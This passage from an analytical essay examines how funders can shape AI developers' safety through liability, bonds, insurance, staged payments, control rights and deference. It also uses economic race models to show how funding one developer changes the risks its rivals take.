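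Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company. This reduces risk if those parties have assets and can control what the company does. Large chipmakers and cloud companies have the assets, but Anthropic's suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares, so making them liable would reduce risk only through their commercial influence. Governments can also regulate safety directly or threaten managers with prison, which deters even people with little money to lose.

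### Bonds and insurance

A bond is money that the developer sets aside and forfeits if it breaks its promise. It ensures that the developer can pay, but somebody still has to detect the breach. It is also expensive, even for developers that keep their promises. If Alder could earn 10% a year on its cash, a $1 billion bond would cost it $100 million a year.

A bond large enough to cover a catastrophe would exclude almost everybody. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies a related rule, which requires a company to own a minimum amount of assets before it may operate. The rule keeps out companies with too little to lose, but also some whose work would be worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. In the model, the best minimum is therefore always below the full harm a company could cause.

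Insurance spreads the cost over time, but companies that cannot pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy it. If a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion in harm, a fair premium for full cover would be $500 million a year. Without insurance, the developer expects to pay only $100 million a year. The other $400 million would buy protection for victims, so the developer won't pay it unless required to.

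Mandatory insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how much care a company takes and set its premium accordingly. A developer that halved the risk would save $250 million a year in premiums. If the insurer can't observe care, the mandate weakens that incentive instead. Shavell's 1986 model predicts that a fully insured company would take no care at all, because its premium would be the same whatever it did. Paying the premium also leaves a company with less of its own money to lose, as Shavell pointed out in 2005. When insurers can't observe care, a minimum-asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance.

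The oil industry provides some evidence that insurers can do this job. In 2001 Texas required drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers set premiums based on each driller's finances and safety history, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar mandate in AI might also favour the largest developers, which would benefit the public only if they are the safer ones. AI insurers would also have less evidence for setting premiums, because no developer has a history of catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of another.

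The amount insurers can cover is also limited. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, which would raise the covered share of a $500 billion harm from 20% to 24%. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the more likely forms of an AI catastrophe. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers already sell AI liability policies, but warns that insurance alone can encourage carelessness.

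Trout therefore wants a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, with one specialist insurer covering the few leading developers, ideally a mutual that the developers own. It could fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, as American car insurers did when they set up a joint institute to test crashworthiness. He would forbid developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. He also reports critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and helped clients hide information. The proposal looks more useful for smaller developers than for large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which could pay $20 billion themselves.

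### Rewards for measured work

Funders can also reward good results, but if they measure only some of the results they want, developers may neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

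The same reasoning applies to a funder that pays for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. A developer divides its effort between capability work, which benchmarks measure, and safety work, which they don't. Let *B*₁ be what another unit of capability work is worth to the funder, *B*₂ what another unit of safety work is worth, and *k* the amount of safety work that each extra unit of capability work displaces. For a developer that doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result implies that the best reward per unit of capability work is

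*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

If *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 3 and *k* = 0.2, the best reward is 0.4, less than half of what the capability work is worth. At *k* = 0.5 it is −0.5, so the funder should not reward higher scores at all. If capability work makes safety work easier, *k* is negative and the reward should be larger than *B*₁. The right terms therefore depend on how much the two kinds of work compete, which people in AI disagree about. They also depend on what the funder values. A venture fund that puts no value on safety work sets *B*₂ at zero and pays the full *B*₁ for capability work.

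Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and advise against bonuses for measured work when the unmeasured work is essential. For example, a homeowner may be able to measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without that care, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum and no bonus for speed. This works only if the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus.

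A fixed payment is also a weak tool for AI funding because customers and investors already reward capability heavily, and a foundation's unconditional grant doesn't change that. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the competing activity when the important one is hard to reward. A funder could require a minimum testing period before each release, or require that a share of the computing power it provides be used for safety research. These limits are easier to check than the quality of the safety work.

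Adding a safety benchmark to the contract gives developers a reason to neglect whatever safety work the benchmark leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A funder could similarly reward a developer for its products and pay a separate laboratory a fixed sum for safety research. That works for general research, but an outside laboratory can't take over the developer's decisions about when to release a model or how to guard it.

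### Paying in stages

A funder can divide its money into tranches, payments that it releases only if the developer has met certain conditions. This limits the loss from a bad choice and gives the funder time to learn. If a share *q* of applicants is careful and the first stage exposes a share *e* of the careless ones, the careful share among the survivors is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)).

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are careful and the first stage exposes 60% of the careless ones. That leaves 50 careful developers and 20 careless ones, so the careful share rises from 50% to 71%, above the 62.5% that made funding worthwhile in the earlier example. If the first stage exposes only 20%, 40 careless developers remain, the careful share is 56%, and the funder should stop. Continuing is worthwhile only if the first stage exposes at least 40% of the careless developers.

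Even a careless developer has a good reason to behave until the large payment arrives. Suppose Birch could gain $20 million by cutting corners in the first stage, but would run a 60% chance of losing a second payment worth $1 billion. The expected loss of $600 million far exceeds the gain, so Birch has a reason to be careful for now, and the funder learns little about what it will do later. A larger second payment improves behaviour in the first stage but makes that behaviour less informative. Evidence that is hard to improve at short notice, such as a developer's past record or the experience of its security staff, is more useful.

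Several similar payments are safer than a small trial followed by one large payment. With the same audits as before, each violation has a 20% chance of exposure, so Alder must have at least $1 billion still to come to be deterred from a violation that would gain it $200 million. If the funder splits $5 billion into five equal tranches, at least $1 billion remains unpaid until the last payment. If it instead pays $500 million and then $4.5 billion, it has nothing left to withhold after the second payment.

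For tranches to deter a breach, the developer must also find the lost money hard to replace. If another investor would provide the missing $1 billion on terms only $50 million worse, a 20% chance of exposure has an expected cost to the developer of just $10 million. Tranches deter little when investors are competing to fund a developer, and more when one funder offers something scarce, such as a large block of computing power. The funder must also be willing to stop paying. An investor whose existing shares would collapse in value without the next tranche may prefer to overlook a breach.

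### What each instrument requires the funder to observe

| Instrument | What somebody has to observe | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranches | Whether the developer met the conditions | Before each payment | No force after the last payment |
| Information rights | Whether the developer's reports are complete and true | Throughout | No power to act on what they reveal |
| Veto | A planned decision and its risks | Before the developer acts | The holder may judge badly or prefer speed |
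| Clawback (a right to take money back) | A breach that the funder can prove | Afterwards | The developer may have spent the money |
| Warranty (a promise to pay if the product fails) | A fault that the contract defines | Afterwards | Rare harms may not appear in time |
| Bond | A breach that the funder can prove | Afterwards | Ties up careful developers' money |
| Insurance | How careful the developer is, as judged by the insurer | When setting the premium | Limited cover and many exclusions |

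Warranties work well for faults that turn up fairly often. With the hypothetical 2% yearly chance of catastrophe from earlier, a promise to pay $1 billion afterwards would cost a careless developer about $20 million a year in expectation, far too little to outweigh a $200 million gain. The same promise would deter far more if it covered faults that an outside test can find, like the penalty in the earlier screening example. Clawbacks can use the same tests, but AI developers quickly spend much of their money on computing, so a bond protects a funder better than a right to sue for money already spent.

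Information rights should usually come first, because a funder that doesn't know what is happening can make little use of tranches, clawbacks and vetoes. These rights can include access to test results, prompt notice of serious incidents and the right to send in an auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. A funder that receives only an annual report may not learn about the shortened tests until months after the release.

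A veto can stop a dangerous release before it does any harm, while a penalty can only discourage one. But a veto demands more of the funder than other controls do, because the funder has to understand the developer's plan well enough to judge it, often within days. A funder that knows much less than the developer may block safe releases and approve dangerous ones. A funder that mainly wants a return may veto a delay that a careful developer would have chosen.

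## When theory says to defer to a developer's vision

A funder with a veto over plans it doesn't understand can easily do harm by using it, so it may do better to leave some decisions to the developer. Legal scholars and economists have studied when this is true, mostly for ordinary companies and from the investors' perspective. The public's interest needs a separate assessment, because investors and the public can want different things from the same developer.

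### Why founders and investors both want control

Founders of technology companies often sell most of the shares but insist on keeping most of the votes. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) think many founders want control so that they can pursue an idiosyncratic vision, rather than to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense, which is the usual explanation. An idiosyncratic vision is a strategy that the founder believes will earn above-market returns but whose merits outsiders may be unable to observe or verify. The founder may be unable to explain the plan without helping competitors, or may have little evidence for it beyond conviction. If the plan works, all the shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings.

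Disagreements tend to come when something goes wrong. Suppose a product is late and the founder asks for more money. Investors can't tell whether the setback is temporary or the founder knows the business will fail. They want control so they can replace the founder or close the company before they lose more, while the founder wants it to keep them from abandoning a good plan. Goshen and Hamdani argue that more monitoring and disclosure cannot resolve the conflict, because the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

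Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first two car companies and wanted to start selling, while he wanted to keep improving the design. They shut down the first company and replaced him at the second. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which was hugely successful. But the second company also succeeded after he left, under the name Cadillac. Goshen and Hamdani therefore use the story to show how much founders value control, and they don't claim that founders are always right.

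Contracts can divide control in many ways. Investors who pay in stages can end a project without holding any votes, and lenders may gain control of a company that defaults. Founders have the most freedom when they hold special shares with most of the votes. Investors are then badly exposed, because the founder may own too little of the company to lose much if it does badly. Goshen and Hamdani see a better balance when the person in control also owns a large part of the company. Anthropic's co-founders hold their majority of general votes through a share with no claim on profits, so only their other holdings could expose them to the company's losses.

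Founders also have more bargaining power when investors are competing to fund their company, so they can keep more control. The control that some AI founders hold is therefore weak evidence that investors have examined their judgement and trust it.

In this theory, a vision is a plan for making money, and investors share the profits or losses. An AI developer's vision may also include views about how fast the technology should advance. If those views were wrong, a founder with a large stake would lose money along with the other shareholders, but most of the people who could be harmed own no shares.

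### What investors get wrong

Investors can also do damage when they are in charge. Goshen and Squire (2016), in *Principal Costs*, call the resulting losses principal costs. (The principal is the party that hires, here the investors, and the agent is the party that acts for it, here the managers.) Either side can make honest mistakes or serve its own interests, which gives four kinds of cost. For an AI developer, they might look like this:

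| Who is in control | Honest mistakes | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Dismissing a careful chief executive because a release is late | A chip supplier pressing for a release that will raise its sales |
| Managers | Misjudging what a new model can do | Cutting tests short to earn a bonus |

Goshen and Squire illustrate investors' mistakes with Don, a rich man who hires Peggy to choose his shares because he knows little about finance. When her choices do badly for a while, he has to decide whether she is unlucky or incompetent. His ignorance also makes him a poor judge of her work, so he may dismiss a good manager or keep a bad one. Peggy may protect herself by buying shares that are easy to explain to Don, even if others would do better. Managers of an AI developer could similarly favour safety work that their board can follow over harder work that would reduce more risk.

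Goshen and Squire expect investors to make more of these mistakes in complex industries, which would include AI. Moving control from investors to managers reduces principal costs but increases the costs that managers cause, and the best division differs from company to company. Goshen and Squire therefore oppose laws that impose one structure on every company. They also predict that, after accounting for differences between companies, researchers will find no general link between structures that favour managers and company value. Field studies of founder control provide evidence relevant to this prediction. R Street Institute's *Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire’s ‘Principal Costs’*, a think-tank commentary, uses the theory to defend the authority of boards and the use of shares with unequal voting rights.

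But Goshen and Squire tell lawmakers to presume that a company has chosen an efficient structure only "in the absence of clear market failures". Harm that an AI developer could do to outsiders is such a failure, because founders and investors can agree on the structure that is cheapest for them and still leave the public worse off.

### How discretion and conviction affect effort

The division of control also affects how hard people work. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that giving an agent more authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. A safety team has more reason to spend three months studying a model if it expects its findings to decide the release date than if it expects investors to overrule it.

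In 2000, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner applied a similar argument to leaders. Employees in their model won't put much work into an idea unless they expect the company to use it. A chief executive known to favour certain projects makes that expectation more credible, so shareholders can gain from a leader who is less objective than they are. In a 2005 paper, Eric Van den Steen treated vision as a strong belief about the right course for a company. A leader with such a belief attracts employees who share it, and they work harder because they agree with what they are doing.

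These reasons to let a safety-minded founder lead apply equally to a founder determined to move fast. A company full of people who agree may also be slow to notice a mistake they all share.

A funder can sometimes encourage a developer to investigate by ruling out the choice it would make without investigating. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, model an agent who must work to learn which decision is right. If the agent's preferences differ only slightly from the principal's, the best rule forbids the highest choices and the choice the agent would make if it learned nothing. For example, a funder might reject a standard eight-week test and allow only a much shorter or much longer one. The developer would then have a stronger reason to find out which of the two a model needed.

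### A model of deference

A model that Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977, which Ball and Gao's work builds on, can show when a funder should defer to a developer. Suppose a developer is about to release a system and somebody has to choose how much risk to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the developer knows it. The developer prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias towards risk. The funder's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one.

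If the funder defers, the developer chooses *θ* + *b*, and the loss is always *b*². If the funder decides without the developer's information, its best choice is 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Deferring is therefore better when *b*² is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. With a bias of 0.1, the loss from deferring is 0.01, about an eighth of the average loss when the funder decides without the developer's information.

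The funder could instead ask for advice and then decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why the advice would be vague. If the funder believed precise reports, the developer would exaggerate them to get the level it wanted. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly tell the funder only whether the right level is above or below 0.3. The funder then chooses the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. (A developer that knows the right level is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying.) The average loss is 0.031, three times the loss under deference. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the funder learns nothing from the developer's advice.

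Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better by deferring to an agent than by asking for the agent's advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The funder can do better still by deferring only up to a ceiling. The best ceiling in this model is 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9, which constrains the developer only when the right level is above 0.8. The right level averages 0.9 in those cases, so 0.9 is the best single choice for them. The average loss under the best ceiling is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, for biases up to 0.5.

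| Developer's bias | Loss if the funder defers | Loss if it takes advice and decides | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

So if the developer has any bias, a ceiling is better than complete deference. The gain is tiny when the bias is 0.1 and large when it is 0.4. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a more general version and finds that letting the agent choose freely within a range is best when its preferences are close enough to the principal's. Trade agreements often use such a rule. Amador and Bagwell (2013) show when the best agreement is a cap on tariffs, below which each government sets its own. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a minimum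 testing period that it is free to extend.

The rule works only if the funder keeps its promise not to interfere below the ceiling. If the developer chooses 0.5 and the funder knows the developer's bias is 0.1, the funder can work out that the right level is 0.4 and will be tempted to insist on it. A developer that expected this would choose 0.6 instead, and the funder would soon learn as little from the developer's choices as from its advice. Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A ceiling fixed in advance leaves the funder less room than a veto to second-guess the developer.

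Dessein also finds that a principal sometimes does best by giving control to an intermediary. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.3, so that the funder's loss is 0.090 if it defers and 0.083 if it guesses. An intermediary with a bias of 0.15 would get more informative advice from the developer because the two disagree less, and letting it decide would reduce the funder's loss to 0.066. A ceiling of 0.7 would bring the loss lower still, to 0.054, but the funder may be unable to enforce one. In that case, an expert body that partly shares developers' outlook could make better decisions than a neutral one that developers tell very little.

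### Whose bias is larger

The funder in this model wants the level of risk that is best for the public, but many investors would like more. Suppose the developer prefers a level 0.1 above the public's best, and the investor prefers one 0.4 above it. If the investor defers, the public loses 0.01. If the investor takes control without the developer's information, it chooses 0.9, and the public loses 1/12 + 0.16, or about 0.24.

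The investor would still choose to take control. From its point of view, the developer always takes 0.3 too little risk, so the investor's loss is 0.09 if it defers and 0.083 if it takes control and guesses. Taking control reduces its own loss by less than 0.01 but adds about 0.23 to the public's. The investor would do better to set a minimum risk level of 0.7, which in practice might be a release deadline. Even that would raise the public's loss from 0.01 to about 0.12.

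Now suppose the developer has a bias of 0.4 and the funder is a government that wants what is best for the public. Deference costs the public 0.16, while control costs only 0.08 even though the government has to guess. Whether the public gains from deference therefore depends mainly on whose bias is larger. If the only choice is between deferring and deciding without information, deference is better for the public when

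*b*(developer)² < *b*(funder)² + 1/12.

The 1/12 is there because the developer knows more. If the two have equal biases, the public is better off when the developer decides.

Governments can be at least as biased as developers, since they also compete with each other. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the use of its models than the Pentagon did.

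### When the funder doesn't know the bias

These calculations assume that the funder knows *b*. Suppose it knows only that the developer is either Alder, with a bias of 0.1, or Birch, with a bias of 0.6. Deferring to Alder produces a loss of 0.01 and deferring to Birch a loss of 0.36, so the funder should prefer deference to guessing only if it is at least 79% confident that the developer is Alder. At that point the average bias is about 0.2, well below the earlier limit of 0.29. The limit is misleading here because losses grow with the square of the bias, so even a small chance of a very biased developer adds a lot to the expected loss.

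In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) likewise find that if an expert's bias is uncertain, it can be best to ask for advice but keep control.

A single ceiling still works fairly well. If Alder and Birch are equally likely, the best common ceiling is about 0.58, which gives the funder an average loss of 0.060, compared with 0.083 from guessing and 0.185 from complete deference. The ceiling restrains Birch every time, but it also restrains Alder whenever the right level is above 0.48. If the funder knew it was dealing with Alder, it would allow risks up to 0.9. Careful developers lose freedom because careless ones exist, just as they get worse terms in a market for lemons.

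The funder could also offer a choice of rules and learn from what each developer picks. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that this sometimes helps. One rule allows a range of moderate decisions, and the other allows only very cautious or very bold ones. Less biased developers choose the second because they sometimes want to be very cautious, while more biased developers seldom do and would rather keep the moderate options. But excluding moderate decisions makes outcomes more variable, so a sufficiently risk-averse funder does better by setting the same limit on boldness for every developer. A funder whose main worry is catastrophe is likely to be risk-averse.

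### Overconfident founders and irreversible mistakes

A developer's bias may come from honest error, and the way people become founders makes this more likely. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people estimate the chance that a planned AI system would cause a disaster. Their estimates average 10%, which is correct, but only people whose estimates are below 5% start companies. Every founder then underestimates the danger, even though none is greedy or dishonest. People who start an AI company because they fear the technology may be selected in a similar way, since they have to believe their own company will handle it better than others would. A founder's conviction is therefore poor evidence that the vision is right.

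Visions also change after funders invest. If competition raised a developer's bias from 0.1 to 0.35, the loss from deferring would rise from 0.01 to about 0.12. A funder that had given up its control rights could do little about this. Anthropic already had outside investors when it dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards lagged. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company had learned that the pledge was unhelpful or had become more willing to take risks.

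The model's squared losses also treat too much caution and too much risk as equally bad. If mistakes on the risky side are *k* times as costly as mistakes of the same size on the cautious side, the funder should prefer deference to guessing only if the developer's bias is below

1 / (√3 × (1 + √*k*)).

This limit is 0.29 when *k* = 1, but only 0.14 when *k* = 10 and 0.05 when *k* = 100. The best ceiling falls too. For a developer with a bias of 0.1, it drops from 0.9 to about 0.68 when *k* = 10. If some of the risky mistakes are irreversible, *k* could be very large.

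Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, analyse technologies such as AI, assuming that nobody can undo a discovery. In their model, a laboratory privately learns about a technology's dangers as it develops it, and it prefers at least as much development as the regulator does. In an invented example, another stage of work is worth 1 to both the laboratory and society if the technology is safe, but costs the laboratory 5 and society 50 if it is harmful. The laboratory will continue if it puts the chance of harm below about 17%, but society would want it to continue only if the chance was below about 2%. As months pass without a disaster, the laboratory's estimate might fall from 20% to 10%. It would then continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop the work.

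Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and show that it can lead to unlimited losses under rules that only tax development. The rule with the best guarantee lets the laboratory develop freely up to a hard limit and then stops it, however optimistic it has become. Freedom below the limit is fairly safe, because if even the laboratory wants to stop, the regulator will too. The regulator can raise the limit only in response to its own evidence, so it needs experts who can judge safety without relying on the laboratory's confidence.

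### The case for deference

Deferring to a developer looks best when the alternative is control by investors who know less than the developer and want to take more risk. Suppose a founder wants to delay a release after a worrying test. The founder has seen the results and can question the people who ran the test, while the investors see a missed deadline and a rival's product. If they can dismiss the founder, the delay may never happen. In the earlier example, protecting the founder from investors cuts the public's loss from 0.24 to 0.01.

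This argument holds even if a developer has the same bias as its investors, because the developer knows more and so makes better decisions. A funder that values safety could therefore help the public by accepting non-voting shares and opposing other investors' demands for more power. Careful founders could also be more willing to take its money, since they would have less reason to fear being overruled later.

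### The case against deference

The main weakness in this argument is that it assumes the developer knows the right level of risk. AI developers don't fully understand the dangers of their own models. If a developer's knowledge removes only a share *r* of the uncertainty, an unbiased funder should prefer deferring to guessing only when the square of the developer's bias, *b*², is below *r*/12. The highest acceptable bias falls from 0.29 when the developer can remove all of the uncertainty to 0.20 when it can remove half and 0.09 when it can remove a tenth. For some risks, such as help with biological weapons, outside specialists may know as much as the developer does.

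Developers can also make deference look sensible by withholding test results, which leaves their funders less informed. A funder can respond by paying for its own expertise and insisting on information rights. If it could remove half of its own uncertainty, its expected loss from deciding for itself would fall from 0.083 to 0.042. That would be enough to make deciding for itself better than deferring to a fully informed developer with a bias of 0.25.

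Complete deference is also hard to withdraw. A funder can give up its votes in a single contract, but it usually needs the developer's agreement to get them back. The funder can avoid this problem by starting with a limit on the developer's discretion and loosening it as evidence accumulates. A limit such as a minimum testing period is also easier for a funder to enforce than a veto. It still needs audits and penalties, because a developer that can break the limit unnoticed has as much freedom as one without a limit.

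## How funding one developer changes the safety of its rivals

A limit or an audit binds only the developer that agrees to it, but funding one developer also puts pressure on the others. Suppose Alder has a 92% chance of avoiding a disaster and Birch an 88% chance, so the chance that neither causes one is about 81%. A funder backs Alder, which spends the money well and raises its chance to 95%. Birch is now behind, so it shortens its tests, and its chance falls to 80%. The chance that neither causes a disaster is now 76%, so the public is worse off even though the funder chose the safer developer.

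Economists study this problem with race models, in which developers compete for a prize and can go faster by taking more risk. In most of these models, developers mainly want to win. Economists then calculate the chance of a disaster, which is what matters to the public.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can catch up by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who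 wins, while for a team with *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. These effects balance when

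*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
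| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and an extra team makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

When everyone knows every team's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. A funder that increased the lead to 0.7 would reduce that chance to 30%, while one that helped the second team narrow the lead to 0.2 would raise it to 80%. In this model, the public benefits when funders back whoever is ahead. But every team in the model cares equally about safety, so funders can't use it to decide whether to back a careful developer that is behind.

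### What developers know about each other

In other models, openness helps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory, according to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

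Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits:

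- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level with safety won't keep to its pace.
- Between that limit and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.9 allows either outcome. Funders can move these limits. If investors rewarded capability more heavily, raising *α* to 3, the limits would rise to 1 and 1.5, and the firms would no longer keep pace. If a foundation instead paid for safety research that raised *g* to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would stop being an equilibrium. Even then, a firm that is already far ahead of safety may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

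Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its internal models until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the disaster rate lies between the two limits, firms keep pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. In their model, openness lets each firm respond when the other speeds up, which gives both a reason to hold back. Openness is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to each other later.

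### How many developers to fund

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models *N* identical laboratories. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's baseline, this hurdle is 5.0% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a common rule that set one speed for all of them, it would be 0.25%.

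In Gan's model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule best for them, development would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed. The figures are therefore useful for comparing cases, but they aren't forecasts.

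A funder that backs a new developer to increase competition would therefore add to the danger, unless the newcomer is much more careful than the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) But in the paper's model, a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare by entering the race. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

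Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead some firms to deploy too early to gain an advantage, and others to delay so they can learn from a rival's experience. A funder that pays for an early release may therefore also help other developers learn from it.

Requiring more safety work helps less than a funder might expect. Gan considers a rule that makes every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the laboratories offset part of the benefit by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows.

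### Cheaper computing for one developer

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when a funder makes computing cheaper. Each developer buys compute at a price and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends *P* on performance and *S* on safety, it achieves

performance *p* = *B* × *P*^*β* and safety *s* = *A* × *S*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* (which have new meanings here) measure how well the work scales with compute. The exponent *θ* is the safety tax. When it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Safety *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

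A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, each developer *i* loses *d*ᵢ. Developers pay for their compute whether or not a disaster happens. In one version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

If two identical developers both get cheaper compute, safety improves only when *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* = *β* = 0.5 and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster doubles its spending on both safety and capability. That chance rises to about 91.5% if *θ* = 0.5 but falls to about 86% if *θ* = 2, because in the second case the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

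A modest subsidy to just one developer can also make a disaster more likely, but a huge subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain. Rivals can then barely compete, so the favoured developer can spend on safety instead of performance. This holds only if the prize is fixed, because a developer that valued greater capability for its own sake might keep pushing ahead even without rivals. The rivals' backers would also have to not respond with more funding, which seems unlikely when investors are competing to fund AI.

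Suppose instead that one developer gets more performance from the same compute. When the safety tax is high enough, subsidising this developer is better than subsidising its weaker rival, because a larger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. When the tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is worse, because the weaker one falls further behind and neglects safety. In one example with a very high tax, subsidising neither is safest.

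### When subsidising the careful developer backfires

Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes *A* is low, meaning that safety takes a lot of work. A less safety-conscious developer expects a little work to be enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the safety-conscious one is better for the public. If their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising its rival may be better.

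They also try defining a safety-conscious developer as one that would lose more from a disaster (a higher *d*). Under this definition, backing the less safety-conscious developer is better in many cases.

| What makes one developer more careful | Who can cause a disaster | Better developer to subsidise |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks safety is much more expensive | Only the winner | The careful one |
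| It thinks safety is slightly more expensive | Only the winner | Depends on the case |
| It thinks safety is more expensive | Either developer | No general rule |
| It fears disaster more, and the safety tax is low | Either developer | The less careful one |
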